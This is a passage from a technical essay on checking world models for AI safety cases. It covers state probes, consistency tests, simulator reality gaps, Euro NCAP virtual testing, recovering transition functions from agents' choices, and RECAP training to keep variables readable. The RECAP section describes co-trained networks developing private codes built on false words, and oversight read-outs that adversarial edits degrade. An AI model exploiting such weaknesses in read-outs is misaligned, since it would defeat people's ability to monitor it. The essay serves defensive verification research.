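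Other read-outs are too inaccurate for a step-by-step check to mean much. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent based on gpt-oss-20b that walks through a small grid, collects a key and unlocks a door. The probe identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before the agent reasoned about its move and 13.1% afterwards. It was within one cell 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% afterwards, but a move takes the agent only one cell, so an error of one cell is as large as the change the check is meant to verify.

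The equation also assumes that the network stores a state at every step, and language models may not. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on descriptions of objects moving between boxes. The model did not consistently store the contents of all the boxes, and seemed to gather the contents of a particular box only after it was asked about that box. Probes applied after each operation were 85% accurate, but mostly because any given object is absent from most boxes. They found 51% of the objects that were present, and only 15% of the objects they reported were really there.

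Building the update rule into the decoder can improve the decoded states, but it defeats the purpose of the check. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, decoded world states from a language model's representations of short stories in which, for example, Mary picks up a football and walks to the garden. Decoders that predicted the football's location directly from a single sentence's activations were right 42% of the time in the simplest version. Adding a model of how locations change between sentences raised this to 51.5%.

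A more elaborate decoder reached 98.1%. It estimated where each person was and who held each object, again with a model of changes between sentences, and then applied a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is and any other object stays where it was. But the decoder did just as well, at 98.5%, when Liu replaced the language model's activations with the plain input codes for the current sentence, so it could evidently track the story without the activations. Object locations decoded this way always follow the fixed rule because the decoder applies it. Checking them against the rule would therefore reveal nothing about the network, and a fair test has to decode each step separately.

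### Tests that don't need the right answer

Sometimes nobody knows the correct state or has a complete update rule. It may still be possible to say how several correct answers must relate to one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, express this as

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

where $P$ is a relation between the inputs and $Q$ is the relation that must then hold between the model's outputs.

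They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 random positions. The evaluation should also stay the same when a player makes the only legal move, but it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of 400,000 positions.

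Each violation proves that at least one evaluation is wrong, though not which one. Passing the checks proves much less, because random sampling can miss many violations. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many inconsistent positions when they searched for them deliberately instead of sampling at random.

Similar tests exist for learned simulators that generate video. *World Models as Group Actions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three rules for a camera moving through a scene: doing nothing should leave it where it is, a movement followed by its reverse should bring it back, and two ways of dividing up the same movement should end in the same place. The Navigation World Model, a recent system with realistic output, broke all three. Its runs also differed from each other when the starting image and actions were the same, by an average of 0.65 over 16 frames and 1.52 over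 64, on a scale that combines position and direction.

Wang and colleagues then trained the system to follow the rules, which lowered its average error on them from 1.73 to 1.50. A larger network doesn't necessarily help. In *WorldCycle* (2026), a model with 14 billion weights produced the best-looking video, but its errors on tests of returning to the start were 1.4 to 8.3 times those of a model trained for that task.

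A video that never changes would pass all three of Wang and colleagues' rules and repeat perfectly, so testers also have to measure whether actions have the intended effect, as *WorldCycle* does. The test of reversing a movement only works for actions that can be undone, which excludes most moves in Othello and many of the things that can go wrong in a warehouse.

*CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether all of a model's answers about a scene could be true together. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, saw a scene from one side and answered up to 70 questions about how its objects would be arranged from other viewpoints. A program turned each answer into an inequality between coordinates, such as "the cube is further left than the ball", and searched for an arrangement that satisfied them all.

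When the models answered questions about one computer-generated scene at a time, such an arrangement existed for 46.3% of the sets of answers, but about 93% of these coherent sets (43.0% of all sets) contained at least one error. For real indoor scenes, 34.5% of the sets were coherent, and nearly all of those contained an error. When the models answered questions about several scenes in the same prompt, only 10–11% of the sets were coherent.

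The test is very sensitive to random mistakes. When Vellamcheti and colleagues randomly reversed 1% of the relations in the correct answers for the computer-generated scenes, only 36% of the sets were still coherent. But reversing every relation can leave a set coherent, because it then describes a mirror image of the scene. Consistency checks are generally weak against errors that follow a pattern. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites an earlier study of questions about common misconceptions, which found little or no correlation between how consistently language models answered reworded questions and how often they were right.

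An agent that receives new observations can also check its beliefs against them. In *Beyond Memory* (2026), an agent keeps written notes on the state of its task. After each update, a separate component checks whether the notes contradict each other, for example by giving the same object two incompatible states, or contradict what the agent has just observed. A false note that is consistent with all the others can go undetected until the agent observes something that conflicts with it.

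## How far do a simulator's answers hold in the real world?

A simulator with the wrong braking force can pass every internal check and still predict the wrong stopping point for the robot. Its other capabilities also depend on how well it matches the real warehouse. Running the program with an earlier braking time shows what the simulated robot would have done, but the real robot might have behaved differently. The declared range of speeds defines where the program is meant to apply, but only measurements can show that its errors stay small there. The definition of `worker_speed` can also stay the same for years while the workers' actual speeds change, for example because they start using scooters.

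Engineers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between what happens in a simulator and in the real system. Makers of automated vehicles have to deal with this gap because they can't rely on road tests alone. Showing that a system's fatality rate is comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026). Regulators therefore accept simulation results as evidence under certain conditions.

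### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The regulation follows a safety-case approach, and UN News (2026) adds that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Credibility means justified confidence in a simulation for a specific purpose, so a simulator can be credible for testing brakes but not for testing cameras. An amendment put to the vote with the global version of the rules requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

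The UN's guidelines on assessing automated vehicles recommend comparing simulated results with physical ones. They also recommend that manufacturers justify any use of a simulator for scenarios beyond those in the comparison. A good match in the tested scenarios is not enough to justify that use.

Suppose the warehouse robot takes 0.2 seconds to react to a braking command and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. The makers of its simulator overlook the delay and adjust the simulated braking rate until the stopping distance from a speed of 2 metres per second matches the measured one.

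| Speed (metres per second) | Real stopping distance | Simulated stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 | 2.4 m | 2.4 m |
| 4 | 8.8 m | 9.6 m |

The prediction matches perfectly at 2 metres per second only because two errors cancel. At half that speed, the real robot travels 10 centimetres further than predicted before stopping, which is an error in the dangerous direction. The makers would have a much better case for extrapolating if they measured the delay and the braking rate separately, although a new problem, such as overheated brakes, could still appear at higher speeds.

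European Union approval rules also set criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues say in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) that these rules cover the team's experience, the evidence and the documentation, but remain "general and qualitative". After a May 2026 workshop on wider use of virtual testing, participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

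### Euro NCAP's spot checks

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) is much more specific. Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars for buyers. Under this protocol, which took effect in January 2026, a manufacturer can use simulation to predict how its car will perform:

1. The manufacturer documents its simulation and compares it with its own physical tests.
2. It simulates a grid of cases, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car at various car speeds and points of impact, and predicts the result for each case.
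3. Euro NCAP picks some of these cases at random and runs them physically.
4. A server compares the two sets of results. If fewer than 75% of the spot checks in a group of scenarios meet the criteria, Euro NCAP doesn't accept the simulation for that group.

Choosing the cases after receiving the predictions stops the manufacturer from tuning its simulation to the tests. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing* has a similar safeguard, which requires manufacturers to hand in their simulated crashes at least two weeks before the physical ones.

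When a car approaches another from behind, the simulated and real results may differ by up to 0.2 seconds in when automatic braking starts, 1 metre in the remaining distance and 1 metre per second in the impact speed. The first version of the protocol marks these limits as provisional. They are reasonable for predicting a rating, but they allow a simulation to be wrong about whether a collision happens. For example, if the simulated car stops just short of the target and the real one hits it at 0.9 metres per second, the results can still count as matching.

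The server also scores how closely the two deceleration curves agree, and the simulation must score at least 0.5 out of 1. Before scoring, the server shifts the simulated curve so that automatic braking starts at the same moment in both, so the score measures the shape of the braking but not its timing. Euro NCAP checks the timing separately in its standard range of cases, but in the extended range only the score counts. A simulated car that began braking half a second too early could pass there if its curve otherwise matched.

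The spot checks are also limited statistical evidence. Suppose Euro NCAP runs eight in one group, so at least six must succeed. A simulation that misses the limits in a third of cases would still have a 47% chance of passing.

Another limit is that the protocol lets manufacturers assume "perfect perception", meaning that every object appears in the simulation as soon as sensors with an idealised field of view could classify it. The physical tests use the real sensors, so they can reveal some cases where this assumption fails. But as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, meeting the protocol doesn't show that the car's perception will be reliable in other conditions.

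### Why a smaller gap may not help

In their October 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the reality gap in tests of automated driving. They divided a test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated:

- the road and its conditions
- other road users
- what the sensors observe
- the vehicle's estimate of its own position
- steering, braking and vehicle dynamics
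- the computer and driving software

A single experiment can mix real and simulated elements, for example by surrounding a real car on an empty track with virtual traffic. Most studies examined the realism of traffic and scenarios (109) or perception (105), while only seven examined how the vehicle estimates its position.

The studies also measured different things. For sensors, 107 compared quantities such as image similarity or object detection accuracy. Ninety-six compared the driving system's behaviour, such as its speed or path, and 37 compared vehicle dynamics such as acceleration. Only 34 recorded safety outcomes such as collisions, and three used all four kinds of measure.

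A difference in the simulated images affects a safety claim only if it changes how the car behaves and that change alters the test result. More realistic rain may do neither, but a delay of a few hundredths of a second can turn a pass into a failure when the car only just stops in time. Recorded images can't show whether a difference affects the result, because they come from one past drive. If the car under test steers differently, its camera images should be different too.

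The most direct check is to run the same scenarios in simulation and on a track. Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024) did this in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, using a simulator in which the driving software controls a virtual vehicle. They used the track data to refine the simulated scenarios and align the two records. This makes the comparison fairer, since a car meant to travel at 50 kilometres per hour may have travelled at 49. But adjusting a simulation to fit a test also makes agreement on that test weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend calibrating and evaluating a simulator on separate data.

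Even a count of how often the verdicts agree can mislead. Suppose a company runs 200 scenarios both ways, and the real car fails 20 of them. It has two simulators to choose from:

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures it finds | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False alarms | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement with the track | 95% | 95% |
| Real failures among simulated passes | 0 of 170 | 10 of 190 |

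Simulator A wastes some engineering time, while Simulator B creates false confidence, because about 1 in 19 of the scenarios it passes would fail on the track. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish complete tables of paired verdicts and report the two kinds of error separately. Only eight of the 235 studies report pass/fail results or how often a person had to take over.

### Accurate parts can make an inaccurate whole

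A warehouse simulator might combine a camera model from one supplier, a braking model from another and a traffic model written in-house. Barbedienne and colleagues explain why checking each part separately isn't enough. The simplest reason is that acceptable errors add up. Suppose the robot is supposed to stop 1 metre before the aisle, and the errors in the parts are at most:

- 0.3 metres in the robot's position
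- 0.4 metres in its braking distance
- 0.2 seconds in the delay before braking, which is another 0.4 metres at 2 metres per second

Each error would use up less than half of the safety margin. Together they come to 1.1 metres, so the robot could end up in the aisle.

One part can also push another outside the conditions in which it works. If engineers tested the braking model only up to 2 metres per second, and the motor model predicts that the robot will reach 2.3 metres per second on a ramp, the combined prediction uses the braking model at an untested speed. Other problems arise only when the parts interact. For example, hard braking might tilt the robot and point its camera at the floor, which neither the camera model nor the braking model would show alone.

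Engineers can use sensitivity analysis to find out which errors matter. In its local form, they change one parameter slightly and see how much the result changes. The braking distance $d = v^2/2a$ has the sensitivity

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial a} = -\frac{v^2}{2a^2}$$

Local analysis is accurate only for small changes. At 2 metres per second and the default braking rate of 1, the derivative of stopping distance with respect to braking rate is −2. If the braking rate falls by 0.1, the robot should need about 0.2 metres more to stop, and the exact answer is 0.22. If the rate falls by half, the same calculation gives 1 extra metre, but the robot needs 2.

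Global methods vary all the parameters across their full ranges, but they need many more runs. For a simulator with 50 parameters, the local method takes 51 runs, while a thorough global method with 1,000 samples takes about 52,000. If each run lasts ten minutes, one computer would finish the local analysis overnight and the global one in about a year. Adding detail to a simulator makes the analysis take even longer, because it usually means more parameters and slower runs.

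Barbedienne and colleagues also criticise the main frameworks for assessing credibility because these were designed for single models and rely heavily on what suppliers report about their own work. Tests of the complete system avoid some of these problems, but a company often needs the simulator before it has a complete system to test.

### What the makers left out

Sensitivity analysis can vary only the parameters a simulator has, so it can't reveal that a missing one, such as how wet the floor is, matters. Running the simulator more times reduces the uncertainty due to random sampling but doesn't reduce any systematic error.

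*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) requires testers to list what a simulation omits as part of the result. In one example, a warehouse robot with a real gripper is tested in a simulated warehouse. The simulation doesn't include contact with people, so that contact stays on the list of remaining risks even if the robot passes every test. The paper also proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. For the warehouse robot, this means that even excellent measurements of the gripper's force can't make up for missing evidence about contact with people.

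The list can include only omissions that someone has noticed. Physical tests can reveal others, but only if the missing factor varies during the tests.

People are harder to simulate than wet floors because they react to the robots. The company could record how workers walk around the warehouse and build accurate simulated workers from the data. Once the robots arrive, the workers may notice that a robot always stops for them and begin stepping in front of it. The recordings couldn't contain this habit because they were made before the robots arrived. A model that matches past behaviour perfectly can therefore fail when the company uses it to assess the robots, because the robots change how people behave.

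Organisations change too. A manager who is behind on deliveries might raise the robots' top speed, postpone brake maintenance or tell staff to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. The company can simulate these decisions once it has thought of them, but it has no equation that predicts when a manager will make them. It can prevent some of them, for example with a physical speed limiter.

### An efficient model or a readable one

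Designers can save computing power by leaving out whatever makes no difference to the AI they are testing. Researchers on the "AI in a vat" project, supported by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, worked out how far this can go. They define the AI's interface with its surroundings as the probability of every sequence of observations given every sequence of actions. No AI, however capable, can tell apart two simulators with the same interface, so testers can use the one that needs less memory without knowing how the AI chooses its actions.

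Suppose a robot handles a deck of 52 cards. It can shuffle the deck or move the top card to the bottom, and its camera detects only whether the top card is red or black. A simulator that stores the order of the deck needs 52! (about 8 × 10⁶⁷) states. But until the robot has gone through the whole deck, the chance that the next card is red depends only on how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. Each count goes from 0 to 26, so 27 × 27 = 729 states are enough.

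The usual way to shrink a simulator is to merge states that lead to the same future observations, but this doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. A state can also be redundant because its predictions are a weighted sum of the predictions from several other states, even if it differs from each of them. Removing such a state can require negative weights, and the model then contains negative "probabilities".

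For example, suppose the three sides of a coin have the values 0.5, 0.6 and −0.1. To someone who can't distinguish the second side from the third, it behaves like a fair coin. To someone who can't distinguish the first from the third, it lands on the second side 60% of the time. Both observers see ordinary probabilities, but a coin can't land on its third side −10% of the time. Similarly, a state in such a model doesn't describe any situation that could occur, so a safety reviewer would have trouble interpreting it.

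Designers can instead use states that describe what an ideal observer would believe after the actions and observations so far. Models built this way, such as the 729-state model of the deck, may be larger, but a person can understand them. Merging their equivalent states also always gives the same smallest model, whichever simulator the designers started from.

A model like this is useful for testing how an AI behaves, but it can omit what a safety claim is about. No one can work out from the 729 states where the ace of spades is. In the warehouse, a worker behind the robot may have no effect on its camera images, so a model that reproduces only the robot's observations could leave that worker out. The company would have to require the model to reproduce collisions as well.

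### When a rough simulator is enough

As in the aisle 7 example, a cautious model can be enough for the claim that the robot will not enter an occupied aisle, and such a model can be quite rough. Suppose that tests with worn brakes and the heaviest load show that the robot always slows by at least 0.8 metres per second every second, reacts within 0.2 seconds and knows its position to within 0.3 metres. A cautious simulator can use the worst value of each:

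$$2 \times 0.2 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 0.8} + 0.3 = 3.2 \text{ metres}$$

The robot must therefore start braking at least 3.2 metres from an aisle that a worker might enter. It will usually stop much earlier than necessary, which wastes time but doesn't weaken the claim. Validation is also much easier than for a realistic simulator, because the company has to support only three limits on the robot and one on how fast people move. The formula adds up the worst errors, so it also accounts for how errors accumulate.

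This is a strong argument for a rough simulator, but it depends on the simulator having the right variables. On a wet floor that halves the robot's weakest braking, the required distance rises to 5.7 metres, and the simulator's answer is no longer on the safe side. The company could use 5.7 metres everywhere, which would slow the robots considerably, or keep them out of wet areas. It would also need a physical barrier or another assumption to rule out a worker climbing through a gap in the shelves halfway down the aisle.

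The safe assumption can also differ between claims. Suppose a forklift follows the robot at 2 metres per second. Its driver takes a second to react, then slows by 0.8 metres per second every second. If the robot brakes at its weakest rate, a gap of 2 metres is enough to prevent a collision. But if the robot can brake at up to 1.2 metres per second every second, the forklift needs a gap of about 2.8 metres. A simulator that always assumes weak brakes would therefore underestimate the danger from behind. To support both claims, it has to use the weakest braking when checking the aisle ahead and the strongest when checking the forklift.

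## Can a read-out be given the missing capabilities?

A read-out can show how the robot's own network represents the situation, including where that representation is wrong. An investigator may need this information to explain an accident, and no simulator of the warehouse contains it.

### Two models of one collision

Suppose the robot drives into aisle 7 at 2 metres per second without braking and hits a worker kneeling at a shelf. A ceiling camera recorded the worker's position, so the simulator's state lists the aisle as occupied, but a probe on the robot's logged activations labels the aisle empty.

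The investigator can run the simulator from two starting states, the recorded one and the one decoded from the network, both with the robot 3 metres from the entrance. From the recorded state, driving on ends in a collision, while braking stops the robot a metre short of the aisle, so it had enough room to avoid the accident. From the decoded state, which has no worker in the aisle, driving on is safe. The robot's choice would have been sensible if the aisle had been empty, so the investigator should look for a fault in how the network detects people. The simulator can calculate the outcomes from both states, but the decoded state has to come from the read-out.

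If the probe had labelled the aisle occupied, the investigator would suspect a fault between detecting a person and braking. Training the network on more pictures of kneeling workers probably wouldn't fix that. The robot would have moved the same way in both cases, so the investigator couldn't identify the fault from a record of its movements.

The probe may also have misread the activations. To check, the company could stage 1,000 drives towards an aisle with a dummy in it. Suppose the probe outputs "empty" in 10 of them, and the robot fails to brake in 8 of those 10 but in only 2 of the other 990. The robot then fails mostly when the probe outputs "empty", so the network itself probably missed the dummy in those drives. If the robot had braked in all 10, a probe error would be more likely. Editing the activations from "empty" to "occupied" would give stronger evidence that the network had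 missed the dummy if the edit made the robot brake.

The read-out lacks a transition function and has the weaknesses in coverage and stability described earlier. Researchers have tried to recover a transition function from an agent's choices, to train networks so that chosen variables stay readable, and to have AI systems write simulators.

### Recovering a transition function from an agent's choices

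An agent's choices can reveal how its environment works, even to someone who can't see its activations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can pursue a wide enough range of goals.

The proof assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent observes the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The proof also assumes that the agent always takes the same action when given the same goal and history so far.

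A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent with regret $\delta$ must achieve each goal of depth up to $n$ with probability at least $(1-\delta)q$, where $q$ is the best possible agent's probability of achieving that goal.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ with

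$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The procedure for finding $\hat P$ gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the company wants to know how often a box falls when a fully loaded robot brakes hard on a ramp, and the true probability is 0.3. The company gives the robot this goal: either turn left now, then brake hard on the ramp ten times, fully loaded each time, with at most $k$ falls; or turn right now, then do the same with more than $k$ falls. The first turn only shows which alternative the robot is pursuing and has no effect on the boxes.

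| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ falls | Chance of more than $k$ falls | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best possible agent switches from right to left at $k = 3$. The procedure subtracts a half from $k$ and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.25. The company needs only the robot's first move for each goal, so it can stop the robot after that move without any boxes being dropped.

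A less capable agent may switch at a different value of $k$. With a regret of 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This allows a wrong move at $k = 2$ or $k = 3$, but not at 1 or 4, so the switch can come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate can be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35.

More attempts make the estimate more precise. Ten attempts require a goal of depth 21, because each one adds two sub-goals (reach the ramp and brake, then get the required outcome) and the first turn adds one more. For a true probability of 0.3, the theorem limits the error to:

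| Goal depth | Regret 0 | Regret 0.5 | Regret 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one reveals a lot about its environment if it can do this for goals that take very many steps. But Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes don't reveal how likely those outcomes are, even if it does so perfectly, because it only needs to know which action is best for each outcome.

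The read-out can estimate the probability of a rare event as zero, which is a problem for safety. Suppose a box falls only once in 1,000 hard stops. Over 100 attempts there is a 90% chance of no falls, so the best agent picks "at most 0 falls" straight away, and the estimate is zero. The estimate is also zero for any other probability below about 0.7%. To distinguish 1 in 1,000 from zero, the company would need about 700 attempts, which means a goal depth of about 1,400, and an agent that is competent at goals that deep.

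### How well the recovery works

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then estimated all 2,000 transition probabilities from each agent's choices. The average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced with goals of depth 200 or more. For the least experienced agents, the error was still 0.155 at depth 600, which makes sense because deeper goals can't recover what an agent never learned.

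All the agents failed completely on some goals, a case in which the theorem gives no useful guarantee, so the low average error is encouraging. But each action could lead to at most 5 of the 20 states, so at least three quarters of the transitions were impossible. If the procedure got all of those right, its average error on the possible transitions was at least 0.12, which is substantial.

The agents also planned with an explicit model learned from their training steps. The procedure had no access to this model, so the experiment was a fair test of whether it could recover one. The experiment doesn't show how well the procedure works on an agent like the warehouse robot, whose network has no separate world model.

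*World Models in Pieces* (2026) clarifies the limits of the theorem. It proves that if an agent isn't competent across the whole set of goals, its choices don't determine the individual transition probabilities, because the same choices would look just as good under a different model of the environment. This is compatible with the low average error in the experiment, since a method can work well on a typical environment without a guarantee for each transition. But a safety case may depend on one transition, such as whether braking on the ramp drops a box.

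*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if their regret is below 0.5. Without that condition, an agent could toss a coin between left and right every time. It would still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, because one of the two alternatives always comes true, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The paper also covers environments that the agent can't fully observe, as when a robot can't see behind shelves, though some transition probabilities may then be impossible to recover.

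### Does the recovered model describe the agent or the world?

The recovered probabilities form a complete transition function, so a user can start in any listed state, choose any action and calculate what follows, including what would happen if the agent acted differently. Because the experimenter chooses the states and their names, their definitions stay the same when the company retrains the agent. The company then repeats the questions instead of training a new probe. Two-step predictions agree with one-step predictions because the user calculates both from the same table. However, the procedure estimates each probability separately, so the probabilities for a single action may not add up to 1. The experimenter should check this.

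The transition function still isn't enough to answer some counterfactual questions. Suppose a warning light and an alarm always come on in the same time step. The transition function gives the probability that both come on, but not whether the light triggers the alarm, so we can't use it to predict whether the alarm would still sound if the bulb were broken.

Coverage is also weaker than the formula suggests. The error limit depends on the agent's regret, which compares the agent with the best possible one. To measure regret, the company would have to know how well the best agent could do, which would usually require an accurate model of the warehouse. The company would also have to ask many more questions than in the experiment. If it divided the warehouse into 10,000 states with five actions each, there would be 500 million transitions, and with 100 attempts per goal, an efficient search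 would take about seven questions for each transition. Skipping impossible jumps between distant places would reduce the total, but it would still be far larger than in the experiment.

The theorem shows that a competent agent's choices must reflect how the real environment works, but it doesn't establish what the agent represents internally. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure recovers the agent's own world model if one instead assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model.

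The difference matters when the robot is wrong. Suppose it switches from right to left at $k = 1$, which gives an estimate of 0.05 for the risk of falling boxes when the true value is 0.3. From the robot's choices alone, the company can't tell whether boxes rarely fall or the robot underestimates the risk, so it needs measurements from the ramp. The procedure can also miss knowledge that the agent has but fails to use, for example because the agent plans badly. A probe might still find that knowledge.

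### Training a network to keep variables readable

Engineers can also make a variable easier to read by changing how the network learns. Dingeto developed a method called RECAP, which adds small linear classifiers, or heads, to the network during training. Each head receives the activations at a chosen layer and predicts a variable that the designers want to keep readable. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

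Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\phi$ the heads' weights, $h(\theta)$ the activations and $y$ the correct labels. The first term is the network's ordinary loss, in this case for predicting text. The second is the heads' error, and $w$ sets its importance. Training adjusts the network as well as the heads to reduce this error, whereas training an ordinary probe leaves the network unchanged. For the warehouse robot, $y$ could be whether a person is in aisle 7, with labels from the ceiling cameras.

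Dingeto first tried this on short texts made by filling in the blanks of a template, so the correct label for every blank was known. New probes could read all the chosen content in all five runs. The ordinary loss rose by only 0.001 nats, which means the network gave the correct next word about 0.1% less probability on average. The heads could not read blanks that came later in the text than the activations they used. This is a useful check, because those activations did not contain that information.

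The second test continued the training of Pythia-160M, a language model with about 160 million weights. The heads had to predict whether certain words had appeared in the recent text:

| Words chosen | Weight $w$ | Balanced training | Extra loss (nats) | AUC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | 1.0 | No | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 1.0 | No | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
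| 64 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 1.0 | Yes | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

An extra 0.010 nats of loss lowers the probability of the correct word by about 1%, and the uncertainty range includes zero. For 512 words, the probability falls by 13–18%, which is much harder to accept. The model has only 768 activations at each layer, so there may not be enough room to keep 512 extra variables easy to read.

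"Balanced" training gives equal weight to cases where a word is present and cases where it is absent. Without it, the heads for 512 words reached a low training loss by always answering "absent", which is right 99% of the time for a word that appears in 1 passage out of 100. This training made nothing readable to a new probe.

Designers therefore can't rely on the heads' own training loss. A head and a network that train together might also develop a code that works only between them. Dingeto found such codes in a related system, where one network describes activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from the description. In all five runs with standard training, the second network came to rely on false words. An independently trained network relied on those words much less. This is why all the AUC figures for RECAP come from probes that Dingeto fitted separately after training.

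RECAP makes it easier to check such descriptions against the activations. On Pythia-160M, a probe ranked true statements above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto then replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing the replacements that least lowered the score people use to judge a description's quality. The probe's AUC was then 0.952 with RECAP and 0.508, about chance, without it.

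### What RECAP adds to a read-out

RECAP helps most with keeping a variable's meaning through retraining, but the company has to keep applying it. After Dingeto removed the heads, the content became harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training. Bringing the heads back from time to time prevented this, using about a tenth of the computation that continuous use requires. The heads change along with the network, so a frozen probe may still fail, but the rule for labelling the data stays the same. The warehouse company would therefore need correct labels every time it retrained the robot, including when another company supplied the network. Adding RECAP to a finished network would also require training that network further.

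The gain in coverage is narrow. For words without a head, probes did no better than on an ordinary network (0.66 compared with 0.70). If the warehouse company chose people and trolleys but forgot ladders, RECAP would not make ladders easier to read. The company can check predictions about people and trolleys against each other more reliably, but it still has to supply the rules for how they move.

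RECAP doesn't let a user ask "what if" questions, because it doesn't give the network a transition function. The chosen content may not even affect what the network does. When Dingeto replaced the activations at the layer the heads used, the network's behaviour barely changed. Velocity edits succeeded in a recurrent network, but that network had to use the velocities to make its predictions, so the result is no reason to expect better here.

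This also weakens the evidence a read-out provides after an accident. Suppose RECAP trains the robot's network to store whether aisle 7 is occupied, but the part that controls the wheels ignores it. After a collision, a probe might correctly read "occupied" even though the robot behaved as if the aisle were empty. The training would have made the read-out more accurate about the aisle but less informative about why the robot drove on. The company would have to test whether the stored variable affects braking before using it to explain the collision.

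The result is still a description of the agent, but one that its designers have pushed to match the world more closely. The evidence so far comes from artificial texts and one small language model, and many results come from a single training run.

### Having an AI write the simulator

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) point out that an AI agent's knowledge of its environment is usually spread across prompts, network weights, stored documents, tools and controller code, which makes it hard to inspect or correct. They recommend writing this knowledge down as an explicit model. A language model would then propose actions, and separate software would check them against the explicit model before the agent acts. The checking software resembles the verifier in guaranteed safe AI, but they did not test the design.

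The written model could be a program, and AI systems can already write simple ones. A warehouse simulator will also need regular changes as the company buys new robots or rearranges the shelves. *World Editing* (Ku, Law and colleagues, 2026) measures how well coding agents can change part of a complicated simulated world without damaging the rest.

The researchers used the computer games Minecraft and Terraria, which players can modify with their own code. Eleven people with experience modifying the games wrote 110 tasks, each with a list of requirements in plain language. An agent had an hour to write the code, build it and try it out. The researchers ran the modified game and checked whether it met every requirement, using tests the agent had not seen.

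The tasks have four levels, depending on how much of the world has to work together. The warehouse examples below are illustrations, and the last three columns give the share of game tasks completed:

| Level | Warehouse equivalent | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Lower a robot's braking rate | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| Entity | Add a new type of trolley | 86% | 72% | 59% |
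| Dynamics | Make wet floors weaken braking | 82% | 67% | 44% |
| System | Add right-of-way rules that affect routes, speeds and alarms | 48% | 56% | 63% |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed 78% of tasks, the most of the seven agents tested, and the weakest agent completed 32%. The seven models came out between May and August 2026, so newer ones may do better. Each agent tried each task only once, and each level had fewer than 30 tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But all seven agents did best on property edits. Tasks at higher levels have more requirements, which makes it harder to meet them all, but property edits were still the most reliable when Ku and colleagues compared tasks with similar numbers of requirements.

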